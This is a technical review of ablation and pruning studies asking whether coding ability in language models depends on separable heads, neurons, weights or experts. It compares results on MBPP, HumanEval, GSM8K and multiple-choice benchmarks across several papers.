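If a model's score already depends on the layout of its answers, a small change in that layout could reduce the score to zero. The 14B model's score fell to exactly 0.0% in every run. A model that had become much worse at programming would probably still solve a few of the easiest MBPP problems, which need only a few lines of Python. Scoring zero in every run is more typical of a model whose answers all break the same rule. Qwen 3B also fell to exactly zero in the preprint, which gave one figure per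 model. This explanation is inferred from the scores. Reading a sample of the damaged models' answers would quickly show whether the software had rejected good programs.

Removing L0H23, a universal head in Llama 3.2 3B, lowered MBPP from 46.2% to 11.4%, but HumanEval only from 51.2% to 47.5%. This supports the idea that MBPP can collapse while programming ability survives. The model could still write Python functions, so the head must do something for MBPP that HumanEval doesn't require. Removing it also lowered HellaSwag from 70.5% to 32.9%. Qwen 7B may show a weaker version of this effect, since removing its code heads also harmed HellaSwag more than any other general test. One of Qwen's five code heads is in the first layer, as are two of the 3B model's, and the study doesn't report a search for universal heads in Qwen.

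The argument is weaker for Llama 3.1 8B. Silencing its code heads lowered its HumanEval score by about the same proportion as its MBPP score, although the two tests use different prompts and the search for these heads used only one of them. A fault in layout would have to affect both tests to explain this. The model seems to have become somewhat worse at writing working programs, because it misunderstood more problems or made more coding mistakes.

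Other studies have distinguished these possibilities by examining what the model writes. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five or eight heads that mattered most for logical deduction in several models. The damaged models still laid out their answers as chains of reasoning, but the steps no longer made sense. If removing the coding heads similarly left a model writing properly formatted code that made no sense, that would be strong evidence that those heads do more than format the output.

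It also matters whether the test requires one token or a whole program. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) removed heads from a 7B model while it predicted single pieces of code. The model's accuracy at completing text strings collapsed only after about 200 heads were removed, and at predicting the ends of lines only after about 400. The heads were chosen differently, so the comparison is loose, but the result suggests that the model has plenty of backup for the heads that handle basic syntax. Removing five heads might still spoil a complete program by making a rare mistake slightly more common at every step.

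### The missing comparison with mathematics

The four general tests (HellaSwag, BoolQ, ARC and MMLU) are all multiple-choice, so high scores on them are weak evidence that the code heads serve only code. GSM8K would be a fairer comparison.

Bair and colleagues could have tested whether coding and mathematics doubly dissociate, because they had found code heads and mathematics heads in the same models and had run both kinds of test. But their detailed results leave blank the cells needed for this, which are the code heads' effect on GSM8K and the mathematics heads' effect on MBPP. The tables also omit the code heads' effect on rhyming and swearing, the other two tasks in which the model writes its answer.

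The lists of heads cannot replace those numbers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the balanced searches for code and for mathematics returned two sets with no head in common, but this does not show that the abilities are separate. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models that process images have one set of heads for naming an object and another for locating it, with little overlap. Removing the naming heads still badly damaged the model's ability to locate objects. Similarly, a coding head might pass on information that a mathematics head needs.

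### Keeping only the code heads

Removing L1H29 alone reduces Llama 3.1 8B's scores to zero on both code tests. But when Bair and colleagues kept only the heads they had found for a task, the models performed poorly, which suggests that five heads don't contain all of a model's coding ability.

Removing the universal heads along with almost everything else was therefore bound to go badly, and it reveals little about what the code heads contribute. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) uses a gentler test to study how a model that writes a program in stages keeps track of which stage comes next. From layer 20 upwards, the experimenters let only a few chosen heads attend to the part of the prompt that describes the coming task and the code written so far. They left the earlier layers alone because interfering with heads there usually stops a model from writing sensible text. When they gave access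 to a control set of heads instead, the model could not carry out the next stage.

This tests whether particular heads are enough to carry one kind of information in an otherwise working model. Bair and colleagues' five code heads could be tested the same way. If the model could still solve MBPP problems when only those heads could attend to the problem description from the middle layers on, that would be much stronger evidence that they carry the information about the task that the model uses to write the program.

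### Heads whose removal improves coding

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the coding results by October 2026. The closest work is the follow-up by Nguyen and colleagues, who asked whether removing a few heads could make a model better at a task. They switched off each head in turn and measured the effect on 374 MBPP training problems. They then formed all 175 possible sets of one, two or three heads from the ten most promising and picked the best set. Finally, they tested that set on the 500 official test problems, which they had not used in the search.

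Coding scores improved in all three models. Llama 3.2 3B rose from 47.8% to 53.0%, Qwen2.5 3B from 60.4% to 62.2%, and SmolLM3 3B from 50.4% to 52.0%. Qwen2.5 solved nine more problems and SmolLM3 eight more, so their gains could be partly luck. Llama solved 26 more, which is harder to attribute to luck.

In the same Llama model, removing five code heads lowered the MBPP score by 10.4 points, and removing at most three other heads raised it by half as much. Removing heads cannot have taught the model any programming, so the improved model must have used skills that the intact model already had but sometimes failed to apply. MBPP scores evidently depend on more than programming knowledge, and a ten-point drop may partly reflect a change in how the model applies that knowledge.

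Nguyen and colleagues offer a possible explanation in a small mathematical model with three attention heads. The model learns two tasks that share an input, U, which is either +1 or −1. It should ignore U on task A and multiply it by a number a on task B. If it multiplies U by t on both tasks, the average squared error from this input is t² on task A and (a − t)² on task B. Training on both equally leads to the compromise t = a/2, with an error of a²/4 on each. They prove that training from very small initial weights concentrates this compromise in a particular head. Removing that head makes t zero, which eliminates the error on task A and raises the error on task B to a².

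They do not claim that this happens in real language models. But if a head serves code at the expense of other tasks, removing it should improve performance on those tasks. In Bair and colleagues' results for code, however, removing the code heads lowered all 24 average scores across six models and four general tests, mostly by a point or two.

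## Removing parts chosen for one programming language, for mathematics or for language

Bair and colleagues did not report how removing the code heads affected GSM8K scores or how removing the mathematics heads affected MBPP scores, so their results don't show whether coding and mathematics can fail separately. Other researchers have removed parts chosen for one programming language, for mathematics or for ordinary language. Where they also tested a different ability afterwards, the results give some idea of what coding shares with it.

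### Neurons for a single programming language

Yin, Gu and Shen (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, looked for neurons that serve only C++, Java, Python, Go or JavaScript. They searched Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a larger model specialised for code, and counted units inside attention as well as feed-forward neurons. They gave each neuron n a score for each language L:

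score(n, L) = average over programs in L of |activation| × |gradient|

The gradient here is taken with respect to the neuron's activation, not a weight. A neuron therefore scores highly only if it is active on a language and affects the predictions, whereas Pochinkov and Schoots considered only activity.

Yin and colleagues discarded neurons with low scores in every language. They called a neuron specific to a language if its score for that language was at least 1.5 times its next-highest score, and kept those in the top 1% overall. This rule is lenient, because a neuron that scores 0.6 for C++ and 0.4 for Java counts as a C++ neuron even though it matters a good deal for Java. Fewer than 0.7% of Llama's neurons and 0.5% of Qwen's counted as specific to one language. Another set, just under 0.9% of Llama's neurons and 0.6% of Qwen's, was highly active in all five languages.

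Yin and colleagues tested each set by zeroing its neurons and running the models on HumanEval-X, a version of HumanEval that poses the same problems in several programming languages. A problem counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. For comparison, they also zeroed equal numbers of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives some of the scores in percent.

| Model | Neurons removed | Language tested | Before | After | After random removal |
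|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | C++ | C++ | 47.6 | 6.7 | 31.1 |
| Llama | C++ | Java | 49.4 | 31.7 | 42.1 |
| Llama | Python | Python | 46.3 | 7.9 | 37.8 |
| Llama | Python | JavaScript | 40.9 | 9.1 | 37.2 |
| Llama | Go | Go | 34.8 | 4.3 | 32.9 |
| Llama | Go | Python | 46.3 | 44.5 | 48.2 |
| Qwen | C++ | C++ | 79.3 | 40.2 | 73.2 |
| Qwen | C++ | Java | 76.8 | 58.5 | 76.2 |
| Qwen | Python | Python | 76.8 | 43.9 | 54.9 |
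| Qwen | Python | JavaScript | 98.2 | 97.0 | 82.3 |
| Qwen | Go | Go | 71.3 | 4.3 | 58.0 |
| Qwen | Go | Python | 76.8 | 71.3 | 67.1 |

Removing the C++ neurons also cut the Java score, by 35.8% in Llama and 23.8% in Qwen. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the C-style syntax that the two languages share. But random removal also lowered Llama's Java score, and removing the C++ neurons lowered it only about 10 points more. In Qwen the difference was about 18 points, so Qwen's result is the better evidence even though its Java score fell less. The Java neurons mattered much less for C++. Removing them lowered Llama's C++ score less than random removal did, and lowered Qwen's by about five points.

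Removing Llama's Python neurons cut its JavaScript score by 77.6%, almost as much as it cut the Python score. Removing Qwen's Python neurons hardly affected its JavaScript score, and did less harm than removing random neurons. But Qwen's JavaScript results are hard to trust, because the intact model solved 98.2% of the problems in JavaScript and fewer than 80% of the same problems in every other language. The evidence that Qwen's Python neurons are especially important for Python is not very convincing either, since removing them lowered the Python score only 11 points more than removing random neurons did.

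The random results also vary a lot. Removing 2,290 random neurons from Llama cut its JavaScript score from 40.9% to 25.0%, but removing 4,656 cut it only to 37.2%. With only one result for each random set, a ten-point difference between targeted and random removal could easily be luck. The effects on Go are too large to be luck. Llama's Go set has 315 neurons, or 0.023% of the total, and after they were zeroed the model solved only seven of the 164 problems.

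### Losing a language without losing the ability to program

Without its Go neurons, Llama solved almost as many problems in Python as before. The problems are the same in both languages, so the model must still have understood most of them and been able to work out solutions. It lost the ability to express those solutions in Go. This loss may be small and still have lowered the score a lot, because Go's compiler rejects programs for errors as minor as an unused import. Yin and colleagues don't report why the programs failed.

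This result matters for the other coding studies because HumanEval and MBPP test only Python. Bair and colleagues' code heads, for example, could be specific to Python. Running the same tests in a second language would show whether a damaged model had lost only its ability to write Python or its ability to program in general.

The set of neurons that was active in all five programming languages is a better candidate for a general coding component. Zeroing it reduced the score to zero in every language, in both models. Yin and colleagues conclude that these neurons encode "universal programming constructs", but they tested only code after the removals, so the neurons might be just as necessary for answering a question about history. Removing the same number of random neurons cut Llama's scores by 54% to 77%. Removing the universal heads that Bair and colleagues found also reduced code scores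 to zero, and those heads are used for much more than code. Running MMLU or measuring perplexity on English text would have helped show whether the damage was specific to code.

Yin and colleagues found some other evidence for a shared core when they compared the models' internal activity on programs that implement the same algorithm in different languages. In Llama, the activity was most similar across languages in roughly layers 8 to 15 of 32, where it was also hardest to infer each token's grammatical role from the activity. The middle layers thus seem to represent what a program does more than how it is written. But similar activity doesn't show that the model has parts reserved for programming.

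### Neurons shared with English

Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, included English in the comparison. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and CodeLlama 7B on 11 languages from GitHub, including the markup language HTML, and on English Wikipedia. For each feed-forward neuron, they measured how often its activation was above zero in each language. A neuron that is often active in Python and rarely in anything else has low entropy, meaning that its activity is concentrated in few languages. They selected about 400 low-entropy neurons for each language, or 0.09% of Llama's feed-forward neurons.

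The table shows how much Llama's perplexity rose on six of the languages after the removal of three of these sets.

| Neurons removed | Python | Ruby | JavaScript | C | C++ | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| C++ | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| English | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.58 |

Removing the Python neurons harmed Python eight times as much as English, and removing the English neurons harmed English almost ten times as much as Python. This is a small double dissociation between predicting Python and predicting English. The ratios are approximate because models usually have lower perplexity on code than on prose, so the same increase in perplexity is a larger proportional loss on code. The main results also lack a control in which random neurons are removed.

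The programming languages overlap much more with each other. Removing the neurons chosen for C++ harmed performance in C more than in C++, and removing those chosen for Python harmed performance in Ruby. For C# and Java, Kargaran and colleagues could hardly find neurons whose removal clearly harmed the chosen language more than the others, even when they removed thousands. C# and Java are also the languages that Llama represents most like the rest. In CodeLlama, which had a long period of extra training on code, only English had a clearly separate set of neurons. Kargaran and colleagues suspect that the extra training made the programming languages share more neurons, but comparing two models cannot establish this.

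The method is also less reliable than it appears from these tables. When Yin and colleagues used it on the same Llama model, removing the supposed Python neurons lowered the Python score by only 7.7% but the JavaScript score by 36.4%. A neuron can be active mostly on Python yet contribute little to writing it. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a program works, and a small increase in perplexity might come from a few tokens that every program needs.

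### Subtracting the weights that ordinary text needs

The best-known attempt to isolate mathematics is *Math Neurosurgery* (Christ, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), which removes individual weights. It scores them with Wanda, the pruning method that Wen and colleagues applied to factual questions, by multiplying each weight's size by the strength of its input. Wanda normally deletes the lowest-scoring weights, but Christ and colleagues looked for the highest-scoring ones, first on GSM8K problems and then on a comparison dataset, either MMLU or RACE, a reading-comprehension test. In each layer, they took the top K% for mathematics and excluded from this set every weight that was also in the top K% for the comparison data. Kum and colleagues later used the same kind of subtraction to find their code sets.

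The subtraction eliminates most of the list. In Llama 3.2 1B, Christ and colleagues started with the top 15% of weights in each layer and were left with 1.51% of the whole model's weights when the comparison text was MMLU, or 1.84% when it was RACE. Roughly 85% to 90% of the weights that scored highest for mathematics therefore also scored highly for the comparison text. Without the subtraction, removing the top weights destroyed the model's performance on everything.

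With the subtraction, removing the selected weights almost eliminated GSM8K performance in five models with one to eight billion parameters. MMLU and RACE scores fell by about as much as when Christ and colleagues removed the same number of randomly chosen weights. Christ and colleagues repeated each removal five times with different samples, and the selected sets overlapped by about 95% when they used at least 100 samples. Most of the accuracies appear only in charts. The effect extended to three other mathematics tests, but the models mostly kept their performance on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ordinary Wikipedia text.

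These results are good evidence that the weights matter more for mathematics than random weights do, but not that they are used only for mathematics. High-scoring weights tend to be large, while most random weights are small. Kum and colleagues made a stricter comparison by matching their control weights for size. Christ and colleagues also tried eight values of K and reported the one that worked best for each model.

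Answer format may also explain part of the result, because GSM8K requires a written solution, whereas nearly all the tests on which performance held up are multiple-choice. The damaged models also did badly on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, which suggests that format isn't the whole explanation. But when Christ and colleagues read some of Llama 3.2 1B's output, they found that its answer to a GSM8K problem had become incoherent. A model that had lost only its mathematics should still write sensible sentences, but with wrong calculations. Llama's answers to the reading and exam questions remained coherent, so it could still write, but perhaps not a long chain of steps.

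Christ and colleagues didn't test code. They also didn't use code as comparison data, so the subtraction would not have excluded weights that mathematics and programming share. A test on HumanEval would therefore be especially informative. If the score stayed about the same after the removal, mathematics would have many weights that coding doesn't need. A large drop might mean that the two abilities share weights, or that the removal impaired long exact answers of every kind.

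Strengthening the selected weights, by multiplying them by between 1.01 and 1.1, raised GSM8K scores by three to six points and left the non-mathematical scores about the same. That is a gain of six to twelve problems out of 200, after a search for the best multiplier and K. It is unknown whether coding also improved.

### Code neurons that mathematics needs

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, tested mathematics after removing neurons chosen for code. They measured each feed-forward neuron's average activity on English, Spanish and Chinese text and on programming problems from MBPP. A neuron's code share is its activity on code divided by the sum of its activity on all four. They excluded the 0.1% of neurons that were most active overall from removal, since removing those would harm everything, and then zeroed the 2% with the highest code share. They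 did the same for each of the three human languages. The table gives GSM8K scores in percent.

| Neurons removed | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Removing the code neurons lowered GSM8K scores more than removing the English neurons in all three models, even though GSM8K problems are written in English. Scores were 16 to 24 points lower than after random removal. The scores are consistent with a sample of 150 problems, which would make a 16-point gap about three times its standard error and unlikely to be due to chance. Single results are still noisy, since removing the random set apparently improved Qwen's score.

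Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the code neurons carry mathematical reasoning. A more mundane explanation is possible, because none of the four kinds of text was mathematical. Digits, equals signs and brackets are common in programs and rare in encyclopedia articles, so a neuron that handles calculations would look like a code neuron even if it had nothing to do with programming. Adding worked mathematics problems as a fifth kind of text would have shown how many of the code neurons are equally active on the mathematics problems.

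Some neurons seem to support arithmetic however it is written. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) separately identified the most important neurons for arithmetic written as symbols, as code and as word problems, and kept those common to all three. Removing these shared neurons quickly impaired arithmetic, while removing an equal number of random ones had little effect. With the attention heads and earlier layers intact, keeping only 100 to 500 of the shared neurons per layer in the late feed-forward blocks almost fully preserved addition and subtraction, but multiplication and division needed more.

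This is direct evidence of sharing, but programming may not need the shared skill very much. A model can write a correct line that adds two variables without doing the sum, because the computer does it when the program runs. The shared neurons would matter more for predicting a program's output than for writing the program.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the effect on mathematics depends heavily on the method of removal. After Kum and colleagues removed their code weights, HumanEval fell to zero but the model kept 81% of its GSM8K score. After Armstrong and colleagues removed their code neurons, the model kept only 14% of its GSM8K score. Armstrong and colleagues removed 2% of the neurons, or about 42 million weights, while Kum and colleagues removed at most 16 million. Armstrong and colleagues also ranked neurons by activity, whereas Kum and colleagues ranked weights by their estimated effect on the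 prediction error. Both groups describe what they removed as specific to code or biased towards it, but they clearly did not remove the same parts of the model.

Training experiments also suggest that coding shares parts with other abilities. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to eight billion parameters on programs, ordinary instructions or a mixture. Training on programs or the mixture generally gave leading or competitive results, including on tasks other than coding. When they damaged the programs before training, for instance by removing all spaces or replacing keywords with nonsense, disrupting the structure harmed the models more than disrupting the meaning, particularly in mathematics and code. Abilities that benefit from the same training plausibly share parts, but training changes the whole network, so these experiments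 cannot identify the shared parts. Waheed and colleagues also had another language model grade the code instead of running it.

### A language network

Neuroscientists find the language areas of a person's brain by comparing its response to sentences with its response to meaningless strings of words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, did the same with language models. They presented 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and selected the units that responded much more strongly to the sentences. Each unit is a single number in the residual stream, recorded after a given layer, rather than a neuron, so a model with 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers has 131,072 units.

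Across ten models, removing the top 0.125% of these units clearly lowered scores on three sets of language tests, mainly of grammar and sentence meaning, while removing three random sets of units of the same size had little effect. Removing 1% left the models unable to continue "The quick brown fox". Llama 3.1 8B produced "of An O of An O of", but it finished the sentence correctly when random units were removed instead.

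The language units responded much more weakly to C++ code and arithmetic equations than to sentences. This suggests that code relies less on them, but it doesn't show how removing them affects coding, which the study's main experiments don't test. Removal would probably impair coding, since AlKhamissi and colleagues say that a model without these units can no longer understand its input and so fails every task presented in words. A HumanEval problem includes a description in English, and a model that cannot continue a familiar sentence is unlikely to complete a function.

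The units are therefore necessary for language, but perhaps also for everything else the model does. Zeroing a number in the residual stream can disrupt many later heads and neurons, so it is much less selective than removing the same share of neurons.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also searched for a reasoning network by comparing units' responses to hard and easy arithmetic. They then removed the selected units and tested the models on multiple-choice mathematics problems, expecting performance to fall most on the difficult ones. This happened in only three of ten models. In others, removing the selected units did no more harm than removing random ones. They did not test whether the reasoning units in those three models matter for code.

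### Language, mathematics and code under one method

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) later studied all three abilities with one method in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, larger than most models studied in this field. Their 46 tasks cover language, formal reasoning (including arithmetic, logic and understanding code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

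For each task they wrote pairs of nearly identical inputs with different correct answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated a neuron's importance by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two inputs by its effect on the model's preference for one answer over the other. A neuron with the same activation on both inputs, such as one that detects plus signs, scores zero. This filters out generally useful neurons, much as subtracting one list from another did for Christ and colleagues.

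Han and colleagues compared the top 0.1% of neurons for every pair of tasks. The overlap averaged 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. Mathematics and code tasks shared substantially more neurons with each other than with tasks outside formal reasoning.

They then disabled each task's neurons and tested all the other tasks. Disabling the neurons for a formal reasoning task lowered accuracy on other formal reasoning tasks by 32.0% on average, and on tasks in other domains by 3.0%. Disabling those for a language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4% and on the rest by less than 0.5%. Every answer was a prediction of the next token, so differences in answer length cannot explain these results.

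The way Han and colleagues disabled neurons could have exaggerated the separation. They replaced each neuron's activation with its value for the other input in the pair. A grammar neuron probably has nearly the same value for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, so the swap would have little effect even if the model needed that neuron to read the problem. This is less of a concern because they got similar results when they replaced activations with zeros or averages.

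AlKhamissi and colleagues found that models without language units fail at everything, whereas the models Han and colleagues tested made grammatical mistakes but could mostly still reason. Han and colleagues removed a share one-tenth as large, chose neurons instead of numbers in the residual stream, and selected for fine distinctions such as singular and plural. Both results can be true if a model needs some basic processing of text for every task and has more specialised neurons for grammar.

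The study tested whether models understand code, but not whether they can write programs that run. Its averages combine code with arithmetic and logic, so they support a separation between grammar and a group of formal skills that includes code, but do not show how well code separates from mathematics within that group.

### Double dissociations with language and with mathematics

Studies using several methods have found evidence for a double dissociation between code and ordinary language, each testing both halves in the same models. Kargaran and colleagues found one between Python and English, and Pochinkov and colleagues found one between code and Wikipedia in Mistral. Armstrong and colleagues also measured prediction error on their four kinds of text. Removing the neurons for one kind raised the error on that kind by an average of 1.8 to 3.4 nats more than random removal did, depending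 on the model. An increase of 1.8 nats multiplies perplexity by about six. The error on the three kinds not targeted changed by less than 0.1 nats on average. The 3.4-nat average, in Mistral, is high largely because of Chinese, where the increase was 8.6 nats, compared with an average of about 1.6 for the rest.

Armstrong and colleagues also report that the four sets have almost no neurons in common, but this follows largely from how they chose the neurons. Each neuron's four shares add up to one, so a neuron with a very high share for code must have low shares for the others. The prediction errors are better evidence, because the selection method doesn't guarantee that removing a neuron will spare the other languages.

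All these results concern predicting or understanding text. None of the studies removed parts chosen for English and then tested whether the model could still write working programs. It might not, since function names, comments and problem descriptions are mostly English. Kargaran and colleagues also found that when the models translate code from one programming language to another, English words become likely in the middle layers before the correct token does. For example, when CodeLlama translated a Java loop into Rust, words such as "range" and "until" became likely in its middle layers.

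No study has shown a double dissociation between coding and mathematics. Kum and colleagues showed roughly the first half in Llama 3.2 3B, where GSM8K performance mostly survived the loss of coding. The second half would require a set of mathematics weights whose removal destroys GSM8K performance and spares HumanEval. Christ and colleagues removed mathematics weights from the same model but did not test its coding afterward. Armstrong and colleagues' results, also for this model, show that choosing the code parts differently can reverse even the first half.

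A fair test would use the same importance score for both abilities. Researchers would exclude weights that matter for mathematics from the code set and weights that matter for code from the mathematics set. They would then remove an equal number of weights from each set in separate trials and run HumanEval and GSM8K each time. If very few weights remained after the exclusions, or if removing them did little harm, that would suggest that coding and mathematics rely mostly on the same weights.

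## Pruning that keeps coding and discards the rest

If a separate set of parameters handles coding, a model should still be able to program after losing much of the rest of the network. Developers have a practical reason to try removing the rest, since a smaller model that only writes code would fit on a cheaper computer.

These pruning methods select what to delete by running a sample of text, called calibration data, through the intact model. They measure how much each part responds or contributes to the output, and delete the parts that score lowest. If the sample consists of programs, this should keep the parts that coding needs.

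If a model used the same parts for all text, the choice of sample would not affect which parts pruning deletes. A large effect therefore means that the model uses different parts for different inputs. It doesn't show that the parts needed for code are few, or that they are used only for code.

In ordinary dense models, where every token passes through all the weights, the choice of calibration data has an uneven effect. Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Language-Specific Calibration for Pruning Multilingual Large Language Models*, removed half the weights of several models, using web text in different languages as calibration data. With one pruning method, Llama 3 8B's perplexity on Arabic was 17.2 after calibration on Arabic and 34.4 after calibration on English (lower is better). But on tests of knowledge and reasoning, calibrating in the language of the test gave the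 best score in only 26 of 50 comparisons.

### Pruning models that specialise in code

Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, tried to preserve coding in dense models. They pruned two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, which Alibaba trained specially for programming, and two sizes of its mathematical counterpart. They recorded each feed-forward neuron's average activation, ignoring its sign, on 800 prompts from the target task and on prompts from two "distractor" datasets, one of questions about passages and one of everyday conversations. The selectivity score is

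S = (average on target − average on distractors) / (standard deviation + ε)

where the standard deviation is taken over all the prompts and ε is again a small constant. A positive score means that the neuron is more active on the target task. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring neurons in equal shares from every layer, and left the attention heads alone.

Like Pochinkov and Schoots's ratio, the score measures relative activity, not usefulness. As Siam and colleagues point out, a neuron that averages 0.5 on code and 0.8 on other text can score the same as one that averages 0.1 and 0.4, although the first is five times as active on code. They recorded activations only while the models processed prompts, so the score could miss neurons that matter mainly when a model generates its answer.

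The table gives HumanEval scores for the code models, before and after fine-tuning, and GSM8K scores for the mathematics models before fine-tuning, all in percent.

| Neurons removed | 7B code | 7B code, fine-tuned | 1.5B code | 1.5B code, fine-tuned | 7B maths | 1.5B maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 85.4 | – | 62.8 | – | 94.5 | 84.0 |
| 5% | 81.7 | 82.9 | 47.6 | 48.8 | 93.3 | 82.5 |
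| 10% | 79.3 | 82.3 | 45.1 | 50.6 | 92.2 | 82.1 |
| 15% | 74.4 | 82.9 | 38.4 | 51.2 | 89.2 | 76.5 |
| 20% | 65.9 | 78.0 | 32.9 | 44.5 | 85.7 | 68.9 |
| 25% | 59.8 | 78.0 | 22.0 | 43.3 | 82.9 | 63.0 |
| 30% | 51.2 | 72.0 | 19.5 | 32.3 | 68.7 | 47.4 |
| 35% | 43.3 | 68.3 | 6.7 | 31.1 | 57.8 | 22.4 |

Siam and colleagues describe a threshold at 15–20% pruning, beyond which accuracy falls faster. The mathematics models and the larger code model roughly fit this description, but the smaller code model lost almost a quarter of its score at the first step, which removed the 5% of neurons least associated with coding. If coding relied on its own separate set of neurons, that step should have done very little harm.

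The scores were still higher than after random pruning at every level and in all four models. The low-scoring neurons therefore matter less to the target task than typical ones. Siam and colleagues drew only two random sets and showed the comparison only in charts.

When they removed the highest-scoring neurons instead, the models nearly failed at about 5% removal and lost all accuracy on the target task near 10%. Answers to the distractor prompts stayed fairly similar to the intact model's. This suggests more damage to the target task, though similarity to an earlier answer is a much easier standard to meet than passing unit tests. The team kept mathematics out of the distractors for the code models because they expected the two abilities to share parts. They don't report whether the damaged code models could still do mathematics.

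They call the critical neurons a small portion of the network. In the 7B model, 10% is about 54,000 neurons, with some 580 million weights. That is nearly 3,000 times as many weights as Kim and colleagues set to zero in their smallest removal.

### What fine-tuning restores

Siam and colleagues then used LoRA to train the pruned code models on about 7,000 programming examples. At 35% pruning, the larger model regained about three-fifths of its lost HumanEval score, and the smaller one more than two-fifths.

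Part of the original loss came from the model failing to end its answers. After 35% pruning, the smaller code model repeated itself endlessly or failed to end its answer in 92% of cases, and fine-tuning cut this to 1.5%. But its HumanEval score recovered only to 31.1%, half the intact model's, so it had also lost other abilities. Pochinkov and Schoots proposed measuring the speed of recovery, which would help show whether the model regained the use of abilities that survived pruning or learned them again.

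### Deleting half the experts

Mixture-of-experts models keep working after much larger deletions than dense models do. Each token uses only a few experts, so deleting the others need not change how the model processes that token. If a token would have used a deleted expert, the router selects the highest-scoring remaining one, so the model still applies the same number of experts to every token. In a dense model, removing neurons reduces the computation applied to every token.

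The best-known method is REAP, from Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*. It scores each expert by

score = average of (router weight × size of the expert's output)

over the tokens that the router sends to that expert. The router weight determines how much of the expert's output the model uses. Because the average leaves out all other tokens, an expert that is rarely active but contributes a lot when it is can still score highly.

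Lasby and colleagues calibrated on programming examples, adding some tool-use data for the largest models. They then deleted the lowest-scoring half of the experts in each layer, without retraining. The table shows the retained fractions, calculated from their scores. MBPP+ is MBPP with more unit tests.

| Model | Experts per layer | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
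| Qwen3-30B | 128 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 64 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 128 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 16 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 160 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

In every model but Mixtral, the two code scores held up better than the multiple-choice scores. After untargeted rounding and layer removal, the code scores held up worse in all eight models tested, so the fragility of written programs cannot explain why they held up better here. This is some of the best evidence that coding and the abilities needed for those multiple-choice tests depend on partly different parts of a model.

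Deleting experts at random harms coding far more than selecting them with REAP. In *Half the Experts, All the Code*, Jha (2026) pruned the newer Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B. When half of Qwen's experts were deleted with REAP, its HumanEval+ score went from 89.0% to 89.6% and its MBPP+ score fell from 77.2% to 72.8%. With only a quarter of its experts left, Qwen scored 78.7% on HumanEval+ and 65.9% on MBPP+. Deleting a random half lowered Qwen's HumanEval+ score to an average of 26.8% over three draws, and lowered Gemma's from 92.7% to 14.2%.

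Jha measured the harm to general ability only by perplexity, which rose on general conversations from 5.2 to 12.0 with half of Qwen's experts removed and to 30.9 with three-quarters removed. Perplexity can be a poor guide to ability, however. The Qwen model that kept a random half of its experts had lower perplexity on code than the intact model but failed most HumanEval+ problems. Lasby and colleagues' multiple-choice scores are therefore better evidence that general ability suffered.

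### Calibrating on web text instead of code

Lasby and colleagues also calibrated on C4, a large collection of web pages, and report that coding accuracy collapsed, but their detailed scores show this for only some pruning methods. The table gives retained fractions for Qwen3-30B. "Code" is the average of HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and "choice" is the average of eight multiple-choice tests, on which guessing scores about 34%. The frequency method counts how often the router uses an expert, and the activation method adds up the sizes of the expert's outputs.

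| Method and share of experts deleted | Code, calibrated on code | Choice, calibrated on code | Code, calibrated on web text | Choice, calibrated on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency, 25% | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Activation, 25% | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.98 |
| REAP, 25% | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| REAP, 50% | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

The two 25% rows with zeros show a double dissociation. With the same method and the same number of deletions, calibrating on code spared coding and harmed multiple-choice performance, while calibrating on web text did the opposite. The difference between the methods also makes sense, because web pages contain little code. An expert used mainly for code therefore gets a low count and a low total, but its REAP score can stay high.

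Mixtral again behaved differently. After REAP deleted a quarter of its experts, it retained 0.91 of its code score when the pruning was calibrated on code and 0.79 when it was calibrated on web text. This gap is much smaller than the other methods produced in Qwen. *Not All Experts are Equal* (2024) had similarly found that calibrating on math competition problems preserved math performance better than calibrating on C4.

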